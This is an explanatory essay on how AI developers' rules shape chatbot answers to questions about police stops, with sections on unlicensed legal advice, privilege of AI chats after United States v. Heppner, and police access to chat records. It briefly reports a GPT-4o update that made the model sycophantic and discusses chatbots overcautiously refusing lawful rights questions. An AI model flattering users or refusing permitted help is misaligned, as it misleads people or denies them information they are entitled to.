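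OpenAI's lack of a specific rule favours the person asking. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the February 2025 Model Spec as "fully covering all the reasons we intend for our models to refuse" requests. By October 2025, the Model Spec also said the assistant should never refuse unless its instructions required it to. If a question about refusing a search breaks none of the listed rules, ChatGPT should answer it.

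### Which rules a user or operator can change

In the Model Spec dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. The hard rules are at the top level, called root. System rules are at the second level, and only OpenAI can change them, for instance to suit a user's age. Operators can change the defaults at the third level, and users can change those at the fourth by asking. Guidelines are the weakest, and even hints in the context can override them.

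OpenAI's rule against helping with crime is a root rule, which means that businesses building on its model cannot override it. A law firm could tell its chatbot to drop the usual disclaimers, but could not authorise it to help a client flee. The assistant also should not reinterpret its rules when a user pleads with it, even if, as in OpenAI's example, the user insists that thousands of people will die unless it complies.

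By contrast, the principle that no topic is off limits is only a guideline, so an operator such as a bank can limit the assistant to certain topics. Nobody has set such a limit in ChatGPT itself, so it should not refuse a question about ICE just because immigration enforcement is controversial.

OpenAI also requires that where local law forces the assistant to leave something out, each reply state what kind of information is missing and why. If a country banned advice on filming police, for example, the assistant should at least tell users there that its answer is incomplete.

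### How stated intent changes the answer

Under the heading "Do not facilitate or encourage illicit behavior", the October 2025 text requires the assistant to refuse requests for help with illicit conduct, including step-by-step instructions and improvements to a plan the user has already made. If the user reveals an illicit purpose, the assistant should refuse to provide even information it would give someone else.

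OpenAI gives the example of two requests about a bomb. One user wants to build a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and asks for its volume in order to buy enough explosives. Another asks only for the volume of a spherical bomb of that size. The calculation is the same, but OpenAI wants the assistant to refuse the first user and answer the second. It also marks a reply as wrong if it refuses the first user but then gives the volume of an ordinary sphere of the same size.

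The information cannot explain the difference, since the formula is in any school textbook. OpenAI's reason in the October 2025 text is that helping someone who has announced a crime would be "an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior". The same reasoning applies to a question such as "How long does a traffic stop usually take?" An assistant can answer a driver who asks this at the roadside, but it should not answer if he adds that he plans to drive off before the officer comes back. It can still tell him the likely consequences of driving off.

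If the user's purpose is unclear, the assistant should normally assume good intentions and answer. It must never ask what the user intends in order to decide whether to refuse, and OpenAI marks "do you intend to actually build the bomb?" as a wrong reply. Asking would achieve little, because a person with bad intentions can lie, and it would make everyone else feel accused. The assistant may still ask a driver which state they are in or whether the officer has said they can go, because the correct answer depends on those facts.

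Users can get around the rule by leaving out a plan that would have led to a refusal. OpenAI accepts that its approach is "not ideal" (October 2025) but thinks it impractical to withhold all knowledge that someone could misuse. It treats such cases as misuse by the user and can act against their account under its usage policies. Model Rule 1.2(d) also depends on what a lawyer knows, but a lawyer can question a client about their plans before deciding whether to help.

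Someone who admits to a past crime has not revealed a plan to commit another. Suppose a user writes, "I broke into a garage last night and the police want to talk to me. Do I have to answer?" He has confessed, but he wants to stay silent, which is lawful. An assistant that explained this right would not be facilitating anything illicit, though it would be if it told him how to get rid of what he took. OpenAI also bars the assistant from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality" (October 2025), so the assistant should not withhold information about his rights in the hope that he will confess to the police.

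### Giving the benefit of the doubt

OpenAI has paired requests in this way since the first Model Spec, published on 8 May 2024. In one of its examples, a user asked for tips for getting away with shoplifting, and the assistant declined. When the user then claimed to run a small shop and asked which methods to look out for, the assistant listed some. OpenAI planned to use that version as guidelines for its researchers and the people who help train its models. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version, lists "Assume best intentions from the user or developer" as a default behaviour.

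OpenAI's rules still included the shoplifting example in October 2025, but by then OpenAI had specified that the list given to the shopkeeper should leave out detailed instructions for carrying out the thefts. A would-be thief posing as a shopkeeper would therefore learn little of use.

Another October 2025 example is closer to a know-your-rights question. A user types only "legal insider trading". Insider trading is usually a crime, but company insiders may trade their own firm's stock if they follow certain rules. OpenAI wants the assistant to explain the lawful kind, and considers it wrong to refuse on the grounds that insider trading is illegal and unethical. Similarly, a smuggler could type "refuse police search", but the words also describe something the law allows.

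A separate rule on hazardous information, also at root level, bars detailed, actionable steps for illicit activities but permits neutral facts. In OpenAI's example, the assistant may give a general overview of methamphetamine but not a recipe. This rule helps with the question about police chases that the American Bar Association's comment left unresolved. If a user asks "Do police here chase people for traffic offences?", the assistant can describe the policy, which is public. If he asks "Will they chase me if I drive off?", he is seeking the same fact, but his wording also suggests a plan, so the assistant should warn him against fleeing and not reassure him about his chances. The assistant can decide this from the user's own words, without asking why he wants to know.

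### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. "Minimize harm" replaced "Stay in bounds", the part that held most of the refusal rules, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new version with that of August 2026. The five levels of authority remain, now in a part called "Be faithful to human intent".

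Neither the report nor the summary of the August 2026 revision in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes a change to the rule on illicit behaviour. The summary deals mainly with teenagers and with false premises in users' questions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new document "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. The substance of the rule has therefore probably not changed, although OpenAI may have reworded it.

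Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI now explains its root rules with less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on not "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws" (October 2026), and considers this a change for the worse. It should have little effect on answers about police encounters, because declining a search breaks no law and help with fleeing was already prohibited. But it could do some harm, since a model that has learned to avoid anything near lawbreaking might start refusing questions that only sound criminal.

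Other changes favour the person asking. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves", which is also the purpose of a know-your-rights leaflet. 日本時事新聞 adds that the assistant should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. A driver who asks about a search should not first have to read about the importance of cooperating with police.

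The new version also covers memories from earlier chats. The assistant should use them only where they are relevant, and should separate what the user said from what it has inferred. Suppose a woman asked ChatGPT in June about the penalties for possessing cannabis, and in November asks whether she can refuse a search of her car. The assistant might guess that she has cannabis with her, but she never said so, and the guess would not be a reason to withhold the answer.

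For users aged 13 to 17, the same rules apply with some additions, such as involving a trusted adult when safety is at stake. If a 16-year-old asks about a police stop, the assistant should still tell him that he can stay silent, and suggest that he call a parent.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they teach little about difficult cases. One difficult case is a message that mixes a lawful question with an unlawful one. Writing a rule down also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has again admitted that its models fall short of the document. *SpecEval* (2025) gives an earlier example, an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, or inclined to flatter users, which OpenAI's specification opposed. A sycophantic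 model might tell an angry driver that the stop was illegal because he clearly wanted to hear it.

### From refusals to safe completions

Until 2025, OpenAI mostly trained its models to either comply with a risky request or refuse it. That works badly when a request has a harmless part and a harmful part, because the model has to refuse both or answer both. In August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, OpenAI described a different method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper by Yuan and colleagues. The new method grades the model's reply instead of teaching the model to classify the request.

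During training, each reply to a risky request gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a driver asks whether he can refuse a search and how to outrun the police. A reply that answers both parts might score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that explains the right to refuse, declines the rest and describes the penalties for fleeing might score 1 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.7. Training pushes the model towards the last kind of reply.

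The researchers reported that the new method made models more helpful overall and safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. The unsafe replies that remained tended to be less serious. But the reward depends on graders correctly judging what is unsafe. If a grader treated "You can refuse the search" as help with evading police, the model would learn to leave out the most useful sentence in the reply.

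OpenAI applies the same idea in its published examples. In the October 2025 text, a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature so that an insurance claim will go through faster. The assistant should decline to help with the forgery but offer to explain how to appeal or where to find a patient advocate. Saying only "Sorry, I can't help with that" counts as a wrong answer, because wanting the claim paid is legitimate. A driver who wants to flee because he fears losing his job over an unpaid ticket also has a legitimate aim, keeping his job, and an assistant can help with the ticket.

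The two approaches sometimes conflict. OpenAI's bomb example forbids an assistant from giving a would-be bomber the formula for the volume of a sphere, even though the formula adds nothing to what he can do. A rule based only on the content of the reply would allow it. Safe completions let a model help with part of a request, but a plainly stated criminal purpose can still rule out information that would otherwise be harmless.

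### Anthropic's usage policy and constitution

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who sends messages to its models, including people who reach Claude through another company's product. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a third-party summary, gives the policy's effective date as 12 November 2026. It describes three tiers of restrictions, the first of which applies to all users without exception.

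Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced the previous version of the policy, which took effect on 15 September 2025. That version prohibited using Claude to violate any applicable law, and its examples included controlled substances and human trafficking. The only section that named law enforcement applied mostly to the authorities and ruled out uses such as predictive policing. A driver who asked whether he could refuse a search would not have breached that policy, because asking breaks no law, but he probably would have if he had asked for help escaping from a traffic stop.

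Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, guides how Claude answers doubtful questions, which a ban on illegal use does not settle. Comparing the two companies' documents, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI relies on rules for action while Anthropic emphasizes character, and he thinks the October 2026 revision may have widened the difference. In practice, Claude has to weigh more considerations, with fewer worked examples to follow.

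Because Claude usually can't check who is writing, Anthropic's constitution suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best reply for the whole group. This advice suits know-your-rights questions especially well. Claude should decline some requests even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to cause grave harm, but it can fulfil others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the rest is large.

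If a thousand people ask, "Can I refuse a search of my car?", some of them may have drugs in the boot. Claude should still answer them all. The answer gives those with drugs nothing that a free leaflet would not, and police keep every power to search that they had before. The others learn about a right that they might have given up without knowing it. Many of the people who ask how to shake off a police car are probably novelists or have just watched a chase on television, but a method that worked could get someone killed on the road, and a novelist can write the scene without one.

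OpenAI's assistant answers the first question by assuming that this particular driver means well. Claude doesn't need that assumption, because telling people their rights would still be the better policy even if half the thousand had something to hide. This weakens the objection that criminals ask about their rights too. The weakness of Anthropic's reasoning is that Claude has to guess who the thousand people are. Nobody has counted them, and a small change of wording, such as "cops" for "police", could change its guess.

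Stated intent matters to Anthropic as well. In the constitution's example, Claude should help someone who asks how to reset the password to an online bank account, but not someone who says the account is his grandmother's and he wants to steal her money. Anthropic also treats overcaution as a failure, including refusing because of unlikely harms and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. When Claude declines, it can still help with part of the task, but it should be open about what it is leaving out. Otherwise, a driver stopped by police could mistake a deliberately incomplete answer for the whole of the law.

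### Google, Meta and xAI

The other developers publish less about how their models should respond. Microsoft released its own rulebook in September 2026, as Constantin notes, but Google, Meta and xAI have mostly relied on usage policies. Those policies are written for users, so they cover what a person may not do with an assistant but not what the assistant should say to someone whose purpose is unclear.

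The December 2024 version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids people to use its models to facilitate illegal activities, such as by providing instructions for making or obtaining illegal substances. It allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, and where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Under Google's short published guidelines for Gemini, the assistant should not produce replies that enable dangerous activities likely to cause real-world harm. Teaching people their rights does not need an exception, because it facilitates nothing illegal, though it would easily count as educational.

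Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, a family of models it released in April 2025, forbids people to use the models to plan, encourage or further any criminal activity, and has no general exception for education. Meta let people download these models and run them on their own computers, where it cannot see the conversations. How a particular copy answers a question about the police depends largely on whoever runs it.

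xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 is much shorter and tells people to obey the law and not to harm anyone. xAI has revealed more through the standing instructions it gives its assistant, Grok, before each conversation, some of which it publishes. Instructions from late 2025 told Grok not to assist users who are clearly trying to commit crimes, and not to give overly realistic or specific help with crime in role-play or hypothetical questions. "Clearly" gives the user a good deal of room. A person who asks about refusing a search is nowhere near that threshold, but neither, perhaps, is someone who asks in a joking tone how to get away from a patrol car.

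### One request under each set of rules

A driver might type, "I've been pulled over and the cop's gone back to his car. Can I refuse a search? And how would I lose him if I drove off?"

Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should answer the first question and decline the second. The second asks for practical steps to commit a crime, and the rule against giving them applies whatever the driver's intentions, so the assistant does not have to decide whether he is serious about leaving. It should still answer the first question, even if the second reveals an illicit purpose, because knowing that he can refuse a search does not help anyone drive away and gives this driver a lawful way to object. The bomb request is different because the would-be bomber needed the volume to carry out his plan, so the assistant should refuse that request entirely.

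Claude should reach the same result by treating the questions separately, since most people who would send the first are harmless and a good answer to the second could be deadly. Google's guidelines support the same result because a police chase is a dangerous activity. A user who sends the second request breaches Meta's policy, but the policy leaves the wording of the reply to whoever runs the model. Grok's response is the hardest to predict, because "If I drove off" may be a hypothetical and Grok's instructions rule out only help that is too realistic or specific. It might offer some vague remarks about escaping, while the others would offer none.

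A reply that fits all five sets of rules could be:

> Yes, you can refuse. You can say, "I don't consent to a search," and it's best to keep your hands where he can see them. He may still search if he has legal grounds, so it's best not to try to stop him. I can't help you get away from him. Driving off from a stop is a crime in nearly every state, often a felony, and people die in police chases. If you think the stop is unfair, or you're worried about a warrant, it's best to stay where you are, say you want a lawyer, and challenge it in court.

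The case is harder if the driver writes, "I'm flooring it as soon as he gets out of his car. Can I refuse a search?" He now plainly intends to flee, but he asks only about something lawful. The assistant should urge him to stay put and tell him that he can refuse the search, since he may be planning to run because he thinks he can't say no. A model that applied the bomb example mechanically would wrongly refuse to answer.

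## Legal information, legal advice and the privacy of the conversation

A lawyer needs a licence to advise a client about a police search, and the law usually keeps their conversation private. An AI assistant has no licence, which mostly affects how developers want it to phrase its answers. In February 2026, a federal judge held that a criminal defendant's chats with Claude did not have the privacy of a conversation with a lawyer, which affects what a user can safely type.

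### Practising law without a licence

Each US state allows only people it has licensed to practise law, mainly to protect the public from bad advice by people whom no court or bar association can discipline. Breaking this rule is often a crime, and in California it is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in jail. Definitions of the practice of law vary by state and can be circular. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), said that the term often means whatever lawyers do.

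Broadly, stating what the law is counts as information, and recommending what a particular person should do counts as advice. New York's highest court drew a similar line in 1967 in the case of Norman Dacey, a non-lawyer who had written a bestseller on how to avoid probate. It reversed a lower court's finding that he was practising law, adopting a dissenting judge's view that Dacey had written for the general public and had no relationship with any particular reader. In 2014 the South Carolina Supreme Court cleared LegalZoom, a website that prepares legal documents, because it only helped customers fill in forms with their own answers, according to Bloomberg Government.

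On this reasoning, a know-your-rights leaflet is safe, even if it includes a script, because it gives every reader the same words. An assistant is harder to classify because it responds to one person's facts, as a lawyer does, but nobody has hired it as a lawyer. Davis doubts that Google was practising law when people used it to look up cases, but that kind of search engine did not write recommendations.

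England and Wales have a much narrower rule. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves a short list of activities for authorised people, such as arguing in court and conducting litigation, but anyone may give general legal advice. An assistant can therefore tell a man in Leeds to ask for the free solicitor without raising a licensing problem.

### How thin the difference is during a stop

An American driver might ask an assistant, "He's asking to look in my trunk. What do I say?" The assistant could reply, "Drivers can refuse by saying, 'I don't consent to a search,'" or "Tell him you don't consent to a search." Both replies give the driver the same words to say to the officer, but the first is information and the second looks like advice.

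Legal information and legal advice are not much easier to separate when the user adds facts. If a driver says that he is in Illinois and that his car smells of raw cannabis, the assistant can state that Illinois courts let police search a car based on that smell. This statement doesn't mention his car, but he can infer that police may search it.

The distinction matters more when the right choice depends on the evidence and on how much risk the person will accept. A suspect in Leeds deciding whether to answer questions in a police interview needs advice from someone who has found out what the police know, and so does an American whom a detective has invited to "clear things up". An assistant can explain the considerations, but it doesn't have the facts to make a confident recommendation. Refusing a car search is different because nearly every driver without a search waiver would get the same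 answer.

A reply can also be legal advice without being coaching. For example, a person might need a licence to give the advice "Tell him you don't consent" professionally, but that advice doesn't help anyone break the law.

### OpenAI's clause on licensed advice

OpenAI restricted legal advice in its contract rules well before the change that made the news. According to an unofficial copy, its earlier *Usage policies* banned tailored legal advice that no qualified person had reviewed and required consumer products in the legal industry to carry a disclaimer about the use of AI and its limits.

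New wording in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective 29 October 2025, barred people from using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. Some readers thought this ruled out the subjects entirely. Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice*, reported that individuals could not use ChatGPT to provide any legal or medical advice, omitting the word "tailored" and the exception for professional involvement. Bloomberg Government found that some lawyers had celebrated too early, since ChatGPT would still give legal advice and draft contracts. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, wrote on X that ChatGPT would keep helping people understand legal and health information.

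The mistake came partly from reading a usage policy as if it were a model specification. OpenAI said that it had not changed the model's behaviour. Even so, if the 2025 wording was taken literally, a driver who asked about his own traffic stop might have breached his contract by getting an answer that OpenAI had trained its model to give.

That wording stayed in place for more than a year. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Usage Policies* records the same text in July and October 2026 and reports no material change between its June and July copies.

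The replacement took effect on 20 November 2026 and removes most of the doubt. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) applies the ban to people "building or offering AI tools" that give others tailored advice requiring a licence. This covers a company that sells a traffic-stop chatbot, but not a driver who asks on his own behalf. The company must involve a licensed professional, although OpenAI does not define how much involvement is "appropriate". The company also may not state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials. OpenAI does not list the narrower wording among the changes in its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), so we can only guess at its reasons.

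A separate OpenAI clause requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in areas such as law and migration, and it now includes "submissions" among those actions. An assistant may explain how to complain about an officer, but an operator should not let it file a lawsuit that no human has checked.

### What developers want the assistant to say

In the first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI told the assistant to give people information on legal, medical and financial matters without giving regulated advice. The assistant should also be clear about its limits, recommend a professional where that makes sense, and keep any disclaimer short. OpenAI kept a similar rule in 2025. During a traffic stop, an assistant can follow it by stating the right, giving the usual words for invoking it, and adding one line about when to ask for a lawyer.

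Under Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025, a business that uses Claude to give consumers legal guidance must disclose that it uses AI and have a qualified professional review the output before it reaches the consumer. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, an alert from a US law firm, treats OpenAI's 2025 clause as following Anthropic's lead. Anthropic's requirements do not apply to people who ask Claude questions for their own use. The review requirement would be hard to meet in a product for live police stops, because no lawyer could check a reply before the driver needs it. An operator could instead have a lawyer approve a set of answers in advance, as legal organisations do with their leaflets.

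Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But...*, asked 20 legal experts how a chatbot should respond to realistic legal queries. The experts mostly wanted it to help people find relevant information and the right questions to ask, rather than give a definitive legal judgment. They also raised concerns about confidentiality and liability for wrong advice. Lawyers have some professional interest in referring people to lawyers. The experts' approach suits a tenancy dispute, where the user can take questions to a law centre next week, but a driver at the roadside needs an answer he can use immediately.

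### Disclaimers, and people with no lawyer to call

One argument for disclaimers is that a fluent answer can sound as if it came from someone who knows the user's case. A lawyer can ask about the evidence, notice a missing fact and face discipline for bad work. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen quoted by Bloomberg Government, says people bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer".

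Disclaimers also protect developers. To sue a lawyer for malpractice, Davis explains, a client needs some kind of agreement that the lawyer would give advice, so a company that disclaims any such agreement is harder to sue. In Texas a disclaimer can have a direct legal effect, because the state's definition of practising law excludes books, forms and software that clearly state they are no substitute for an attorney's advice. Legislators adopted that exemption in 1999, after a court ruled against a program that helped people write wills. It is uncertain whether the exemption covers a chatbot.

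Oliver Roberts, another lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg Government, expects OpenAI's restriction to hurt mainly people who represent themselves, because they will keep using ChatGPT for legal advice. Anthropic also found a need for such advice among some of its users, who said they could not reach or afford a professional. Telling these people to consult an attorney helps only if they also learn which attorney to consult, when and at what cost.

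A more useful referral depends on the person's situation. For a driver, it could be, "If they arrest you, ask for a lawyer. You can get one free if you can't afford it." If detectives have asked someone to come in next Tuesday, that person has time to call the local public defender. Some offices, such as Broward's, help people before prosecutors file charges. A sentence like this can also serve as a disclaimer, because it shows the user what the assistant cannot do for them.

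### Lawsuits and bills

The Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". Under an order that became final in February 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and stop claiming that its service performed like a real lawyer unless it had evidence. The Commission's complaint concerned false advertising, so the order is less of a risk for companies that don't make such claims about their chatbots.

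In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence when it helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. The dispute is about court filings that cost the insurer money, whereas a police department would struggle to show a similar loss from a driver politely refusing a search.

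State laws on professional chatbots, such as the Illinois ban on AI therapy that Baker Donelson describes, have mostly concerned health care. New York's Senate Bill 7263, introduced in 2025, would go further by letting people sue the owner of a chatbot that gives substantive advice reserved for licensed professionals, including lawyers. The owner could not avoid liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine. If the bill passed, developers might stop their chatbots from answering New Yorkers' questions about police stops, although the same answers would still be on the ACLU's website.

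A developer could challenge such a law under the First Amendment, but the outcome would be uncertain. Upsolve, a New York non-profit, wanted to train people who were not lawyers to give free advice on debt-collection lawsuits. In 2022 a federal judge blocked the state from prosecuting them. An appeals court overturned that order in September 2025 and sent the case back. It agreed that the state was regulating speech, but held that the judge had applied too strict a test and thought the state might have good enough reasons for the regulation.

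### Privilege and *United States v. Heppner*

Attorney-client privilege prevents the government, or an opponent in a lawsuit, from obtaining certain conversations between lawyers and clients. In New York's federal courts, the privilege applies only if the conversation is between a client and a lawyer, was intended to be confidential and was in fact kept confidential, and had the purpose of obtaining or giving legal advice. The privilege lets a guilty client tell the truth to someone who can help. A related rule, the work product doctrine, gives weaker protection to material prepared for a lawsuit or trial.

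Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, considered whether attorney-client privilege or the work-product doctrine covers chats with an AI assistant. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, had learned that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. He used Claude to write reports on his possible defences, without his lawyers suggesting it. A grand jury then charged him with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. FBI agents arrested him in November 2025 and searched his home, where they seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers argued that he had used information they gave him, had written the documents for his discussions with them, and had later shared the contents with them.

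Judge Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read the documents. Claude is not a lawyer, and that alone defeated the claim of attorney-client privilege. He also found that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic had disclosed in its privacy policy that it collected users' messages and could share them with third parties, including government authorities. He thought the question of purpose was closer, but held that it depended on whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude. Prosecutors had asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, and Rakoff relied on its reply, which said that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. A disclaimer that protects a developer can therefore count against a user's claim to privacy, although Heppner would have lost even without it.

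Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Heppner also lost the privilege in anything his lawyers had told him that he then typed into Claude. The work product doctrine did not protect the documents either, because he had acted on his own and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. Rakoff left open a different result if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, since it might then have functioned like an expert working for them. A public defender's office that gave its clients a chatbot and supervised its use would have a better argument than Heppner did.

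Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the decision flawed and warn that it threatens the access to legal services that AI tools can offer. They ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would also lose the privilege. Ira Robbins, a professor whom Rakoff cites, takes the opposing view that privileges depend on a trusting relationship with a human professional who owes duties to the client. That explains why talking to a machine differs from talking to a lawyer, but it is a weaker reason to deny the privilege to a defendant who speaks little English and needs an AI translator to talk to a lawyer.

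### Rulings since *Heppner*

Other courts have ruled more favorably for AI users, mostly in civil cases. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counts at least eight opinions in roughly four months, all from trial-level judges and none binding on other courts. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan protected the AI materials of a woman representing herself. It reasoned that programs such as ChatGPT "are tools, not persons", so giving them information was not the same as giving it to an opponent. A Colorado court followed in *Morgan v. V2X*, but it made the plaintiff name the tool he had put confidential information into. In *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York state court blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of a defendant who had no lawyer.

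These decisions rest on the work product doctrine, not attorney-client privilege. The Texas Lawbook points out that they also address a different question from Rakoff's. He held that Heppner's documents were never work product, whereas the courts in *Warner* and *Morgan* considered whether using an AI tool waived that protection. The Texas Business Court disagreed with Rakoff more directly in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. According to Jones Walker, a law firm, the judge rejected the argument that a non-lawyer's chats with an AI tool can never be work product. He read the chats privately and protected most of them.

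A person facing police has little reason to rely on these protections. The civil courts stressed that someone who represents themselves in a lawsuit is both party and advocate. A suspect who has a lawyer but consults an assistant on his own more closely resembles Heppner. A driver who types at the roadside is probably not preparing for a trial, so the doctrine may not cover what he writes. The Fifth Amendment offers little help either, since it generally does not protect the contents of what a person chose to write.

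### How police get chat records

Police can often get an assistant's chat history without asking the developer. They can read it on a phone if they have a warrant to search the phone or its owner agrees. In Heppner's case, agents found his documents at his home.

OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires US authorities to have a warrant or its equivalent to get the content of chats. A subpoena or court order is enough for other data about the user. The request must identify the account and the period it covers. OpenAI will preserve records for 90 days if police ask, and for another 90 if they ask again, which gives them time to get a warrant. It tells the user before handing anything over, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional, such as when someone is in danger.

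People in the European Economic Area and Switzerland get ChatGPT from OpenAI's Irish company, which requires an order authorised by a judge under Irish law before it discloses user data. Britain is outside that area, so users there deal with the American company. British police can request data through international channels, including a data-access agreement between Britain and the United States, and OpenAI may accept a foreign order directly in some cases.

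OpenAI may disclose data without any of this paperwork if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the data is necessary to prevent it.

### When OpenAI contacts the police itself

OpenAI also refers some users to police on its own initiative. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that automated systems flag possible violations and trained staff review the flagged accounts and conversations. Staff escalate the most serious cases and notify police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a method or a time.

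OpenAI has faced pressure to report more users to police. In June 2025 it banned an account without telling police, and the account's owner later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes chief executive Sam Altman's apology for not alerting police. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI promised to review the thresholds its detection systems use.

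OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company did not break the figure down by country or type of threat, or give one for an earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether referrals are rising or how many were justified. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. In one case that OpenAI cited as a success, it told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer complains that investigators received only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

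Asking "Can I refuse a search?" falls well short of OpenAI's stated threshold for referring a conversation to police, and so does admitting to shoplifting last week. A driver who types that he will run the officer over if the officer comes back to the window could well meet it, even if the driver is only venting, and a referral may then cause him more trouble with the police than the traffic stop would have.

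### When a user starts to describe what happened

Suppose a user in Ohio writes, "Detectives want to talk to me about a fight last night. I only hit him because he". A lawyer would want to hear the rest. An assistant does not need it, because the user has the same right to stay silent whoever started the fight, and a prosecutor might one day read the end of the sentence aloud. A good answer should therefore include a warning:

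> I don't need to know what happened to answer this, and it's safer to keep the details for a lawyer because police or a court may be able to get these messages. You don't have to talk to the detectives. You can say, "I'm using my right to remain silent, and I want a lawyer." If you can't afford one, you can call the public defender's office and ask whether it can help before you're charged. Don't delete any messages about the fight. If anyone is still hurt, call 911.

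The warning conceals no existing evidence, and a defence lawyer gives the same one at a first meeting, which weakens the objection that it helps guilty people hide the truth. A stronger objection is that it could make people hold back facts that the answer depends on, such as whether they are on probation. The assistant can address this by asking for the specific fact it needs rather than the whole story. It should also give the warning only to users who begin to describe their own conduct. If it added a notice about subpoenas to every answer about filming police, people would soon stop reading the notice, and some might conclude that asking about their rights was itself suspicious.

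The reply should advise against deleting messages because a frightened user might respond to the privacy warning by wiping his phone. He is free to stop typing, but destroying what he has already written, once he knows that detectives are investigating, could be a more serious offence than the punch.

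## How chatbots have answered: refusals, errors and uneven treatment

Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of how AI assistants answer questions about police stops or encounters with immigration officers. Researchers have measured refusals on other sensitive subjects and errors in other areas of law, and a few people have posted individual conversations. These results suggest which mistakes assistants are likely to make on these questions, but not how often they make them.

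### The closest tests

*AI vs COPS at Walmart*, self-published by a group that calls itself an independent lab, comes closest to a direct test. In late 2025 the group asked several chatbots whether a driver can refuse when an officer at a Walmart asks them to step out of the car. It did not name the models or score the replies. It reports that the chatbots joked or told stories at first, then became more careful once the testers insisted on a fixed set of rules, and sometimes declined to answer without more facts.

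The lab thinks the most responsible reply was often not to answer. That is a poor standard for this question, because *Mimms* settled most of it. Under that ruling, a lawfully stopped driver must get out of the car if police order it. A chatbot could explain this in one sentence and add that the rule may differ for someone police haven't detained.

There is even less evidence about immigration officers. *What authority do ICE agents have* (Kim, 2025), a blog post, includes a reply that the blogger's friend received from Microsoft Copilot after asking whether ICE agents can make arrests without a warrant signed by a judge. Copilot answered that one is "not always required" and that agents often use administrative warrants. That is right for an arrest in the street, but a reader might assume it also applies at their own front door, where courts dispute agents' power to make an arrest without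 a judge's warrant.

A larger study, *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025), took 100 legal problems from Reddit posts, 25 of them about crime or traffic, and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. In late 2024, the researchers gave the problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked each model to cite and summarise a relevant law. Two lawyers compared the summaries with the actual laws. The rate of false or inaccurate summaries differed significantly between the cities.

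In one problem, a defendant in Sydney was thinking of fleeing before his last court date and wanted to know what would happen to his case. The model replied that the court could proceed without him and issue a warrant for his arrest. This explained the consequences of fleeing, as a lawyer may also do, without helping him flee. But the model cited a section of law about offenders challenging decisions of the parole authority, so the graders marked the summary as a major error.

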